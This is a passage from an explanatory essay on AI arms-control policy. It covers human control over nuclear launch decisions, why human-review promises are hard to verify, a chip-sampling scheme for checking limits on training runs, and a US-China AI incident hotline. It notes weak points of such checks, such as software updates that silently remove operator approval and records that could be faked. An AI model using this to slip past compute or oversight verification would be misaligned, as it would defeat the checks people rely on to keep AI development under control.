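The nuclear rule is also easier to write than one on autonomous weapons. It covers one decision by a few people, and only two governments had to agree on the wording. "Autonomous weapon" could mean anything from a missile defence system to a drone that follows a tank on its own for the last hundred metres of flight, and many governments already own some of these weapons.

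However, the Lima statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead to it. If an AI system reports an attack and recommends a response, a president with a few minutes to decide may simply approve it. A stronger agreement would also cover how long leaders have to decide and whether they get evidence from a warning system that doesn't rely on the same AI.

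### How far anyone could verify these promises

Past nuclear agreements limited things that inspectors could count, such as missiles, bombers and submarines. A promise of human control instead concerns procedures and software. An inspector could watch an officer turn a key in a command centre without learning whether the officer would ever question the computer. A drone that needs an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other.

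Governments could show one another some evidence, such as training manuals, exercises in which officers reject a false warning, or logs from an attack that went wrong. This would help, but it wouldn't prove what a country would do in a war. Complete access to the system would prove more, but it would also show a rival how to disable it, so no nuclear power is likely to grant such access.

Limits on training large models should be easier to check, because training uses many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can compare it with the owner's account. They would need to examine only a sample. If a fraction f of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one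 of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of chips are being used to break the agreement, inspecting 300 chips at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody can fake the records, and neither is true today.

The United States and China have made a smaller start. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let each government explain an accident before the other treats it as an attack, but it couldn't detect cheating. Lifland argues that the two countries need to go much further, because making AI safe may take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China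 that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China refused.

The opening pause would set back the country that made it if China didn't respond, but it would be easier to verify than a promise of human review. Governments could therefore first agree to limit the size of training runs and use chip and electricity records to check compliance. This would give them time to develop tests of human review. For example, each side could plant false warnings in its own exercises while observers from the other side watch.
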